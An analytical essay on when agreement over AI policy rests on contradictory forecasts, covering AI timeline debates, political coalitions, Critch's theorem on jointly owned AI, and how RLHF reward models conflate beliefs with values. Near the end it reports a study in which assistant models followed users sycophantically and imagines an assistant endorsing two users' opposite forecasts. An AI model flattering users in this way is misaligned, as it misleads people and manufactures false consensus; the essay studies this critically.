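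Forecasts on the AI 2027 side have moved in both directions. When the scenario came out, the median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and Larsen. By the time of the joint essay, those dates were two to four years later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update went further. The two sides wrote the joint essay when their expectations for the next few years were unusually close. Even then, the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and it could hardly agree with confidence now.

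This provides a natural test of whether agreement on the recommendations depended on shared expectations for the next three years. If it did, the agreement should now be breaking down, but there is no reason for most of it to do so.

- **Transparency and the watch for secret progress** have become more valuable to both sides. The missing evidence in METR's report shows why. People who expect an intelligence explosion need that evidence to see how close it is, and people who doubt the estimate need it to check the figure. Kapoor and colleagues, too, want better evidence about the prospects of AI improving itself.
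- **Expertise in government** survives for the same reason. An official who can't tell a real acceleration from a company's advertising is badly placed in either future.
- **Research on alignment and control** survives, but the argument about priorities becomes more urgent. Kapoor and colleagues still regard alignment as one defence among many and want resilience to become central. If superhuman AI researchers do arrive in 2027, the AI 2027 team has very little time left to get beyond control.
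- **The rule about critical systems** survives for current AI. It will come under pressure when somebody claims that a new system has earned an exception.
- **Diffusion** is the weakest point. With the invented stakes above, someone who raised the probability of rapid change from 0.1 to 0.5 would turn against it. Neither side seems to have withdrawn its support, but the AI 2027 team now has a reason to say which uses of AI it had in mind.

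In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework as correct "unless and until" something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern of the past. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it. Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, thinks their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. If he is right, the camps disagree more about when change will come than about whether it will, and a policy that is useful at any speed of change should appeal to both.

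### What would show that an agreement is spurious?

Agreement on a policy is spurious only if no single forecast would leave every supporter wanting the policy. Supporters can have different reasons, and even contradictory forecasts, without their agreement being spurious, as the agreement on control research shows.

A minister could test whether an agreement rests on contradictory forecasts by asking each supporter, "If you came to accept the other side's forecast, would you still want this policy?" With two supporters, one honest yes is enough to show that it doesn't, because both would then want the policy under the same forecast. If both say no, she needs to ask how likely dangerous AI would have to be before each of them changed sides. The campaigner and the firm would both support pre-release approval over some range of probabilities, but there is no probability at which both would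 support exclusive licences.

After eight weeks, the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could explain each other's views accurately, so they could presumably have judged policies from each other's point of view as well. Asking them about policies would have told us more about the prospects for agreement than another round of estimates. It wouldn't have settled everything, because people with the same measurements of AI's research abilities still disagree about what those measurements imply (METR, 2025).

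Supporters may also give false answers, or not know how they would react, so their answers should be checked against their behaviour. If people drop a policy as soon as their forecasts move towards those of their allies, their support probably depended on the difference between the forecasts. If they keep supporting it, their support didn't depend on the part of the difference that has closed. Their reaction to an amendment that fills in a vague clause can reveal the same thing.

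### Senators, celebrities and a grand bargain

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By these standards, the vote is less informative than its margin suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort, argued that Congress shouldn't stop states from protecting people until it had passed its own protections, such as those for children online. Other opponents of the moratorium cared about states' rights or the dangers of advanced AI. These reasons are compatible, because a state that remains free to legislate can both protect children and guard against disasters. The opponents could therefore all gain in the same future.

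The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium did not all share a preference. Ted Cruz, its leading advocate, voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. His vote was strategic, and the Pareto principle doesn't apply to strategic votes, as Mongin argued about elections. The coalition would be spurious only if some senators wanted to leave the matter to the states because they expected strict laws, and others because they expected none. We can't tell from this vote whether they did. Later votes on federal rules that override particular state laws would be better evidence.

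Leicht's *A Coalition For The Future* describes a proposed "grand bargain" over those rules, which people discussed at a conference in late 2025. Safety advocates would get federal regulation of the most advanced models, and those who wanted faster development would get rid of state laws they detested. Leicht met few people there who would have refused it. Each side would accept something it disliked to get something it wanted, so the deal is an ordinary trade, not a case of spurious unanimity.

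The agreement could come to rest on contradictory forecasts during drafting. This would happen if safety advocates signed because they expected the federal rules to be strict, while their opponents signed because they expected them to be weak. Each side would then think it had outwitted the other. Leicht reports that the two camps deeply distrusted each other, and that some people wondered whether they could do better by outwitting the other side. Precise rules would remove that temptation, but they might also prevent a deal.

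In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised a statement on superintelligence that drew a more unusual group of signatories. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The text mentions fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction.

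All of those fears could come true together, so the range of motives isn't evidence against the agreement. Signatories could also disagree about how long the ban would last. One might want superintelligence eventually and expect scientists to make it safe within twenty years, while another never wants it and expects that the conditions for lifting the ban will never be met. The second would still prefer a temporary ban to none, so both would sign if they shared the first one's forecast, and their agreement therefore passes the test.

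A signatory who thinks superintelligence is impossible gives up nothing by supporting the ban, and may have signed out of little more than dislike of the companies. The signature makes the list longer but gives a minister no evidence about the danger. Not everyone in the debate supported the statement, either. Leicht calls it "divisive" and says it confirmed many observers' worst worries about the safety movement.

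### Common ground between rivals

Some researchers are trying to build agreement. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published in March by the American research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the debate as polarised and propose that humanity must meet two interdependent conditions to benefit from AI. The first is that people have institutions and practices that let them live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives. The second is that rival powers have a security arrangement stable enough to give them time to build those institutions.

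The proposal focuses on goals that people with different forecasts can share. RAND takes a similar approach elsewhere. *Framing the Challenge* describes debates that stall over timelines, capabilities and risks, and *Planning and Preparedness* raises the question of which "no regret" investments would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. The two conditions are harder to classify than these investments, because they describe outcomes and not how to reach them. People can endorse both conditions whether they think a ban or faster development would preserve human control.

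In a summary from Fudan University in China, also titled *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures in which they lose their "capacity for self-determination". That shared interest doesn't require contradictory forecasts, since neither government wants to lose control to a machine, whoever built it.

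It is less clear whether the US and Chinese governments will act on it. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. In November he met President Xi in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

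A binding version could be sound or spurious, depending on what each government expects from it. Suppose a rule that keeps humans in military decisions removes the advantage of having better AI, which is worth +5 to the country that is behind and −5 to the country that is ahead. If each government secretly thinks it is behind, both will want the rule, but they can't both be right. Now suppose the rule also prevents accidents, which is worth +1 to each country. If both governments thought they were equally likely to be ahead, each would expect to gain 1, so a single forecast could justify the rule for both. The agreement would pass the test but still be fragile, because a government that discovered it was ahead would expect to lose 4 by complying.

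## Should a jointly owned AI system favour the owner who predicted better?

Two governments that expect different things from AI could build one system together instead of racing each other, but they would have to agree beforehand whose wishes it should follow when the two conflict. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied this problem for two principals (people or bodies on whose behalf a machine acts) who disagree about both facts and values. He assumed that they would want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one principal without making it worse for the other, when each judges it by their own beliefs before the machine starts work. He proved that a machine following such a policy must give more and more priority to the interests of whichever principal better predicted what it observes.

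In effect, the principals bet their influence over the machine on their forecasts. Such a bet is not an improvement under No-Betting-Pareto, so the test conflicts with the theorem.

### Who gets the cake?

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will see a green one. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

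A robot that gives their interests fixed weights can't carry out this plan. Suppose Alice's utility has weight r and Bob's has 1 − r. Giving Alice everything then scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and halving the cake scores 20. The robot gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, and halves the cake in between, whatever colour it sees. Alice and Bob would both trade the halving robot for one that follows the bet. (The lopsided robots are different, because whoever always got the cake would want to keep things that way.)

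The bet does badly on the tests for spurious agreement. No shared probability of red would lead both Alice and Bob to prefer the bet to halving, because Alice would prefer it only if that probability was above 2/3, and Bob only if it was below 1/3. The bet also produces 30 units of total utility whatever the colour, while halving produces 40.

### The rule and its proof

The general rule covers a machine that makes a series of observations and acts after each one. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and adding up to one, such that the machine always chooses the action a that maximises

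w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | h, a].

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and h is its full history, including its past actions. P₁(o) is the probability principal 1 would have assigned to those observations at the start, assuming the machine acted as it did. E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility principal 1 expects, after learning the history, if the machine takes action a. The terms for principal 2 work the same way. The formula is recursive because the value of an action depends on what the machine will do later, so we have to work backwards from its last decision.

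At any moment, principal 1's share of the priority is w₁P₁(o) / [w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)]. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with shares of influence in place of probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that if the principals have the same beliefs, the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum, because P₁(o) and P₂(o) are always equal and the shares stay constant.

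In the proof, the machine can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between any two policies. If two pairs of expected utilities are achievable, then so is every pair on the straight line between them, which makes the set of achievable pairs convex. At any Pareto optimal point, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].

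This sum is also the expected utility of a single imaginary decision-maker who believes a hidden coin has been tossed. With probability w₁ the coin landed heads, in which case the world works as principal 1 believes and principal 1's utility is the right one to maximise. If it landed tails, the same holds for principal 2. A single decision-maker does best by updating on the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after the observations o is proportional to w₁P₁(o), and that of tails to w₂P₂(o), which gives the formula.

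The hidden coin is a fiction in which evidence that Alice was right about the world also counts as evidence that her values are correct. Critch remarks that someone who followed such a rule might feel they were finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world. The proof doesn't support that feeling, since correctly predicting the colour of a cake doesn't affect whether Alice deserves to eat it.

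### The campaigner and the firm share a machine

Suppose the campaigner and the firm jointly own a machine that will learn whether AI is dangerous (state D) or not (state N). They start with equal weights, and their probabilities for D are still 0.7 and 0.05. If the machine observes D, the campaigner's share of the priority becomes

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.93.

If it observes N, the campaigner's share becomes 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.24.

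If the machine runs the exclusive-licence scheme and can cancel it once the state is clear, a machine with fixed equal weights would cancel it in either state, because the two parties' gains add up to −1 in both. The machine with shifting priorities keeps the scheme in both. It scores the licences at 0.93 × 5 − 0.07 × 6, or about 4.3, in D and at −0.24 × 6 + 0.76 × 5, or about 2.4, in N. Whichever party loses the bet therefore loses 6 under the scheme. Like the observer who adds up each party's own expected gains, the rule gives people's interests more or less weight depending on the state.

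One observation is also weak evidence about who forecasts well. The firm gave D a one in twenty chance, and events that unlikely do happen. The rule rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what occurred, whether through skill or luck.

### A walk across a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule. The agent moves over a grid called FrozenLake, which they modified to have two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move goes as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

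When the ice was not slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the odds in principal 1's favour by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight consecutive successful moves, the odds had risen about sixfold and the agent turned towards goal 1. When the ice was slippery, the agent's first move went wrong. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so principal 1's priority fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

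An owner who expects nothing more from the machine may stop cooperating, so the researchers also tracked how likely the losing principal would think success was during the journey. At each step, they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey in the world the loser believed in. The results suggest that a loser can get very little warning. On firm ice, principal 2 still expected a good chance of success until the agent changed direction, and then the estimate dropped sharply. On slippery ice, principal 1's estimate fell sharply after a single slip.

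The experiment confirms that the rule behaves as the theorem implies, but it uses only a small grid and no human owners. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2018), one reviewer also objected to the name "reinforcement learning". The agent calculates its moves from two models supplied in advance and doesn't learn from rewards by trial and error.

### Why both owners would sign

Critch doesn't think machines ought to work this way. In a December 2020 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, he said the theorem was "not normative" and the behaviour it describes could lead to many bad outcomes. He wanted to help people cooperate. Anyone negotiating over a shared machine has a fallback, such as building their own. If the negotiators settle on a plan that could have been better for both, one of them may find it worse than the fallback and leave unnecessarily. Critch fears that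 with powerful AI, this could lead to a wasteful contest over technical standards or even a war.

Suppose the campaigner and the firm share the machine's working time, and doubling an owner's share is always worth the same to that owner, whether it goes from 10 to 20 percent or from 40 to 80. The machine then does best by dividing its time in proportion to the current priorities, so the campaigner gets 93 percent of it in D and 24 percent in N. Beforehand, the campaigner values this arrangement as much as a guaranteed 62 percent of the time, and the firm values it as much as a guaranteed 67 percent. If each could do as well alone as with 60 percent of the shared machine, both would refuse an equal split but accept the bet.

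The two figures add up to 129 percent of a single machine, which is possible only because the owners disagree. Their disagreement makes the deal attractive but also flawed. An onlooker who gave D a probability of 0.4 would value the deal the same as a guaranteed 41 percent for the campaigner and 29 percent for the firm, and so would think both better off with an equal split.

However, the owners can cooperate without a fully Pareto optimal plan, as long as both prefer the plan to their fallbacks. If the campaigner got 75 percent of the time in D and 36 percent in N, each owner would still value the deal at slightly more than 60 percent, and neither could get less than a quarter of the machine. In return, each would give up part of what they expect to win. One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought that real people often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto optimal one that favours the other side, so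 a limit like this might also make the deal easier to reach. Critch argues for full Pareto optimality because nobody knows the other side's fallback exactly, and any gain the plan gives up might have been the one that persuaded them to cooperate.

### How little the loser may keep

If a jointly owned AI system gives more priority to the owner who predicted better, each new observation can shift the priority again. Suppose the system records each week whether its engineers find a serious fault. One owner expects a fault in 60 percent of weeks and the other in 50 percent, and they begin with equal priority. If faults turn up in 300 of the next 500 weeks, the second owner's priority falls from one half to about 1/24,000. That owner's forecast was only ten percentage points off, but after less than ten years the system gives almost no weight to what they want.

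Economists know this effect from markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that when consumption is shared Pareto optimally among people with different beliefs, only their beliefs and how heavily they discount the future determine who survives in the long run. Filan suggested to Critch that people broadly put up with institutions like the stock market, where better-informed traders have an edge. Critch, who used to work in finance, answered that there have been revolts against it, such as Occupy Wall Street, and that concentrating resources on the best predictors leaves out everyone without a powerful institution behind them.

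The loser might not honour the deal either. Critch and Russell say that the approach could make negotiations more successful "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after it has settled their bets. In the time-sharing example, the firm has 7 percent of the machine after D, but it could still build its own and do as well as it would with 60 percent of the shared one, so it will leave unless something prevents it. The campaigner can foresee this, which makes the promise of 93 percent worth less from the start. If the firm leaves, the race that the shared machine was supposed to prevent would begin just when both owners had learned that AI was dangerous.

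### Do the owners have a reason to be honest?

The machine can follow the rule only if it knows what its owners believe. The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other. One NeurIPS reviewer thought the rule would prevent cheating, because an owner whose model explains the observations gains priority. In 2017, however, Critch listed honest reporting as an unsolved problem and warned that people might exaggerate their fallbacks, or misstate their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions matter to them.

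The time-sharing example supports Critch. Suppose the firm honestly reports 0.05 and the campaigner knows this. If the campaigner reported 0.34 instead of its real belief of 0.7, it would get 87 percent of the time in D and 41 percent in N. It would value that as highly as a guaranteed 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for an honest report, and the deal's value to the firm would fall from 67 to 55 percent. Because the firm gives D such a low probability, the campaigner gets nearly all the time there even with a modest forecast, so it can lower its report to protect itself in N. Reporting a forecast close to the other owner's works like insurance, and an owner who copies the other's figure keeps a fixed weight whatever happens.

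In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a related problem, which is how to get people to be honest about their preferences. In one of their models, people first work for themselves while a robot watches, and the robot then acts to increase the sum of everyone's payoffs. If people earn a large enough share of the total payoff through their own work, they have no reason to disguise what they want, so the robot can learn it by watching them. This solution doesn't carry over directly to negotiable machines, because their owners can also gain by disguising their forecasts.

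### Settling the disagreement first

When owners disagree because one of them knows something the other doesn't, it is better for them to share the information than to bet. Critch gave Filan the example of a guest who agrees to record a podcast without knowing, as the host does, that the recording company doesn't respect privacy. Both are happy with the plan at first, but the guest has unwittingly made a losing bet. Critch suggested that "informed trade" might one day be a right, as education is now. He also doubted that people often reach the settled disagreement his theorem assumes, because in his experience they always find some unnoticed confusion or difference in information if they talk for longer.

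His later work with David Krueger, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), puts the steps in that order. An independent service would first help the owners resolve their factual disagreements. The machine would look for a plan that suits both sets of beliefs only if discussion failed. The owners would need reassurance that nobody would exploit any misconception they revealed, so they might share it only with the machine. Critch and Krueger also warn that if machines can always find a plan that everyone likes, people may lose an important reason to find out who is right.

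The machine may have more accurate probabilities than its owners. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that the bargain is then bad for the owners as a group, and recommends more effort to bring their probabilities together. He also suggests that using the machine's own probabilities to work out what each owner would ideally prefer could be justified. In the time-sharing example, if the machine had good evidence for a probability of 0.4, the bet would be bad for both owners by the machine's estimate, but Critch's rule would still require the machine to carry it out.

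Pitis's suggestion, unlike the rule, lets a machine learn to trust the better forecaster's predictions without serving that person's interests more. The machine could pool its owners' forecasts, shift the pool towards whoever has the better record, and keep the weights on their interests fixed. Owners who disagree would then miss a bet that each would rather have made. Anyone who accepts Mongin's argument from reasons will think this a small loss, because the only thing in favour of the bet was that the owners agreed to it, and no single forecast could justify that agreement.

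### People who signed nothing

Critch told Filan that his work was most likely to do harm if someone simply ran the formula. People would sign up because the plan looked good by their own beliefs, and those with mistaken beliefs would suffer badly. He had seen scattered interest in the framework but no group of researchers building on it. Research on AI agents still mostly assumes a single user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that negotiate bills or make sales calls for a single principal, and finds that the field has neglected even the question of how they stay loyal to that principal while talking to others.

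For a shared office assistant, one of Critch and Russell's examples, the rule may be harmless. The colleagues can understand the bet, recover from losing it and buy another assistant. But when two nations share a powerful AI system, most of the people who would bear the loss had no part in the bargain. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts as possible principals both those a system acts for and those it merely affects, but Critch's theorem covers only the principals whose beliefs and utilities go into the formula. If a government's forecast is wrong, the system will give less weight to the interests that government represents, including those of citizens who predicted correctly.

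## Can AI systems trained on many people's preferences tell beliefs from values?

The jointly owned machine in Critch's theorem takes each owner's beliefs and values as separate inputs. Companies that train AI on many people's preferences usually collect only choices between answers, and a choice doesn't show how much it depended on the person's beliefs and how much on their values.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a person picks answer y over answer y′ is

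1 / (1 + e^−[r(y) − r(y′)]),

where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means a chance of about 88 percent. Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose the campaigner and the firm work as raters, and a prompt asks whether the government should grant exclusive licences. One answer recommends the licences, the other recommends the status quo, and both raters choose the licences. The campaigner expects AI to become dangerous (state D) and the firm doesn't, but the data don't record either forecast. Once everyone knows that D is real, the campaigner gains 5 from the licences and the firm loses 6. In the safe state (N), these payoffs are swapped. If a model learns from the raters' choices that "licences are good", neither rater would accept its conclusion in both states.

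Real raters are inconsistent, and the reward model infers how strongly they prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it. Suppose each rater follows the formula above, with their own expected gain in place of the difference in scores. The campaigner then picks licences about 85 percent of the time and the firm about 99 percent. A reward model fitted to both raters' choices scores licences 2.4 higher than the status quo. The table compares this lead with the leads the same raters would produce if they shared a forecast or knew the state.

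| Proposal | Each rater's own forecast | Shared forecast of 0.45 for D | Both know D is real | Both know N is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licences | 2.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pre-release approval | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Incident reporting | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 1.4 |

With the raters' own forecasts, approval ranks above reporting, and licences are not far behind. With the shared forecast, reporting ranks first and licences fall below the status quo. The reward model is trained only on the first column. This application of Mongin's idea to reward models is inferred from how the training works, and no one has demonstrated it in a deployed system.

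Fitting a score to many answers at once doesn't remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues show that, if every answer can have its own score, the reward model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This method, which voting theorists call the Borda rule, favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable, even for contradictory reasons, over answers that a narrower majority loves.

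A practical reward model must score every possible answer with one set of parameters, so its scores may not follow even a unanimous preference. The survey reports a proof by Ge and colleagues that a simple model of this kind can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. Such a model could reject licences only by accident, and it could reject incident reporting the same way.

### What a choice carries with it

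One person's choices can also mix belief and value. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and has to choose between two short clips of its movements. If they believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, they will prefer the clip in which it moves left. If they believe the left side is a dead end, they will prefer the other clip. Their goal is the same in both cases, but a machine that knows the left side is a dead end, and assumes the person knows it too, will conclude from the first choice that they like the left side for its own sake.

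Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip as the reward collected during it plus V, the person's estimate of all the reward that will follow. The machine learns both parts from the person's choices. The two prove that, under certain consistency conditions, the reward part expresses the person's real goals even if the beliefs behind V are wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds that a standard method applied to choices of this kind confuses the two parts, which can make the result severely misaligned.

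Their solution would not help much with the licence question in the form the raters saw. Almost all the consequences of a recommendation come after the answer ends, so nearly all the difference between the two answers is in V. For the campaigner that difference is 1.7, which already combines the probability of D with the gains in each state. A machine could learn more from choices between longer stories, such as one in which the government grants licences and AI then proves dangerous.

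*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether changing people's beliefs changes the preferences they report. One group watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the rules and overtook safely, another watched a video of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

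People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either. The analysis used 46 people in each group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Still, the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so different values are unlikely to explain the result. An RLHF data set would record only that some people like caution more than others.

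### What more comparisons cannot reveal

Collecting more choices of the same kind would not separate the campaigner from a person with opposite beliefs and opposite values. A second rater might give D a probability of 0.3, lose 6 from licences in D and gain 5 in N. That rater's expected gain is −0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 1.7, the same as the campaigner's, so the two would choose licences over the status quo equally often. Varying the questions helps, but Duffie's second challenge still applies, because caring less about what happens in D can look the same as thinking D less likely.

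A position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a different limit on what pooled comparisons can reveal. When subgroups have conflicting preferences, the comparisons can't show both how large the subgroups are and what each one wants, even with a larger sample.

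The paper simulates two groups with opposite preferences over five features of an answer. The fitted reward model gives every feature a weight close to zero, as if nobody cared about any of them. Its mean squared error is 0.008 for the pooled population but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group. When the paper varies how much the groups differ, the error within groups rises from 1.08 to 4.32 times the pooled error. A developer who looked only at the pooled error would think the model had learned its task well.

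The paper recommends that researchers disclose the make-up of the subgroups, report results within each one, measure what the data leave undetermined, and show how much the results depend on assumptions about the mixture. These disclosures would reveal a hidden conflict over which answer is better, but not the incompatible beliefs behind the agreement on licences, because the campaigner's group and the firm's group choose the same answer. Reporting each group's results separately would make that agreement look stronger.

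Halpern and colleagues describe some models in which two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of rater in a population, but one is not. With one comparison each, a population in which nobody cares can look the same as one divided between strong opposite preferences. But these types are patterns of preference, and the campaigner and the imaginary second rater have the same preference about licences. An extra comparison helps to tell them apart only if it covers something on which they differ.

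Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider a single rater whose priorities may conflict. Their running example is a runaway trolley that will hit one of two groups. A person may want an automated rule to save the most people, to save members of their family, and to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately. The last priority depends on what the rule does across all cases, so no single comparison can express it. Flanigan and Si prove that the usual pairwise comparisons can lose all information about some priorities of this kind.

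Forced choices also hide indecision. A person may be torn between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers, or may not care whether they get an old sandwich or a plastic bag. In either case, they may answer at random. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately.

Flanigan and Si's emphasis on rules suggests a way to expose spurious agreement, although that is not their purpose. A rater could judge a rule that covers both possibilities, such as "recommend licences if AI is dangerous, and otherwise don't". The campaigner would like this rule and the firm would prefer its opposite, even though they gave the same answer about licences.

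### Representing many points of view

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and views differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced three forms of it.

- **Overton pluralism**, named after the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable, means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large parts of the population agree with it. The first test concerns facts and the second popularity, so a common value and a common mistake can both qualify.
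- **Steerable pluralism** means that a model can faithfully answer from a chosen perspective. If the campaigner's perspective comes as one package, the model will recommend licences, and it will do the same for the firm. If a user can choose the forecast and the values separately, the agreement disappears. With the campaigner's values and the firm's forecast, licences lose 5.45.
- **Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. Everyone in our example supports licences, so a perfectly calibrated model would recommend them every time.

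None of the three definitions requires a model to separate beliefs from values, but each could allow for it if developers asked people about both. For example, a distributionally pluralistic model could match people's forecasts of D as well as their views on licences, and its answers about D would then be sharply divided. Checking only a model's recommendations isn't enough to show whether it separates the two. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one area of organisational decision-making, models that reasoned very differently gave similarly accurate outputs.

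A related programme applies voting theory to AI training. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking a jury to rank the possible answers and combining the rankings with an explicit rule before training the reward model. People can then see which rule was chosen and argue about it. But a rule that follows unanimous rankings will put licences above the status quo if every juror does.

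Conitzer and colleagues note that theorists also study how to combine probabilities, but the paper's two main training proposals combine rankings or ratings. Another of its suggestions comes closer to collecting reasons, because each rater would justify a ranking by saying how well the answers satisfy principles from a fixed list. The campaigner might cite public safety and the firm economic growth. Those reasons sound compatible because a policy can serve both. To reveal conflicting beliefs, the list would also need an entry for the forecast each rater relies on.

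According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), writers on AI alignment often appeal to Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up preferences. But the theorem assumes shared probabilities, so it doesn't support a reward model that adds up choices based on different forecasts. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* divides misalignment into problems of objectives, information and principals. It places information problems between people and the machine, and treats conflicts among principals as conflicts of values or interests. Two principals who want the same policy because they disagree about the facts fit neither category well.

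In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three answers and three judges, who could accept more than one answer. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers each won approval from two or more judges. A method that trains on a single winner would discard all but one of these answers.

That figure doesn't show that the participants share a hidden consensus. They accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more answers approved by a majority. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable.

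Its written justifications are more useful here. Participants explained each rating, and Chua and colleagues use examples to show that the discarded answers had coherent support. Some of this support is clearly compatible. For example, people could date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Researchers could use the same design to look for a single answer that people accept because of contradictory forecasts.

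An AI assistant might even create the appearance of consensus. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argue that a model can represent many views across all its conversations while agreeing with each user. They want a model to acknowledge the limits of its perspective, point out when reasonable people disagree, and change its position only for good reasons, not because a user is displeased. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 198 cases and GPT-4o in 100, and found that both tended to follow the user and scored poorly on changing position for good reasons. Both models are now old, and the researchers call the test a small illustration.

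Suppose the campaigner tells such an assistant that AI is dangerous, the firm tells it that AI is safe, and both ask about licences. The assistant could agree with both forecasts and recommend licences to both. Each would then be more confident in a forecast that the other rejects, and a survey would show that both support the policy.

### Tools that look for agreement

Some AI systems are designed to find statements that a group will endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced one called the Habermas Machine in October 2024. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the steps. Participants write their opinions, and a language model drafts several group statements. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions. Participants then rank the top four drafts themselves. They can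 also criticise a statement, and the system revises it in response. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements, and the system took dissenting views into account instead of simply adopting the majority's view.

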